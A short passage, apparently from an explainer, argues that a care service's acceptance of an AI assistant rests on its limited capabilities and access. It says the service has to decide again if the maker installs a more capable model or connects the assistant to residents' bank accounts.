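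Both reviews are about catastrophes, so the health service can't use them to judge whether a model will pester its residents or keep their secrets. But METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic is still relevant to the care assistant. Suppose the service accepts the assistant because a model with one locked dispenser and one phone line can't do much damage. If the maker later installs a more capable model or connects the assistant to the residents' bank accounts, that reason no longer holds, and the service has to decide again even if the assistant does just as well on every test.
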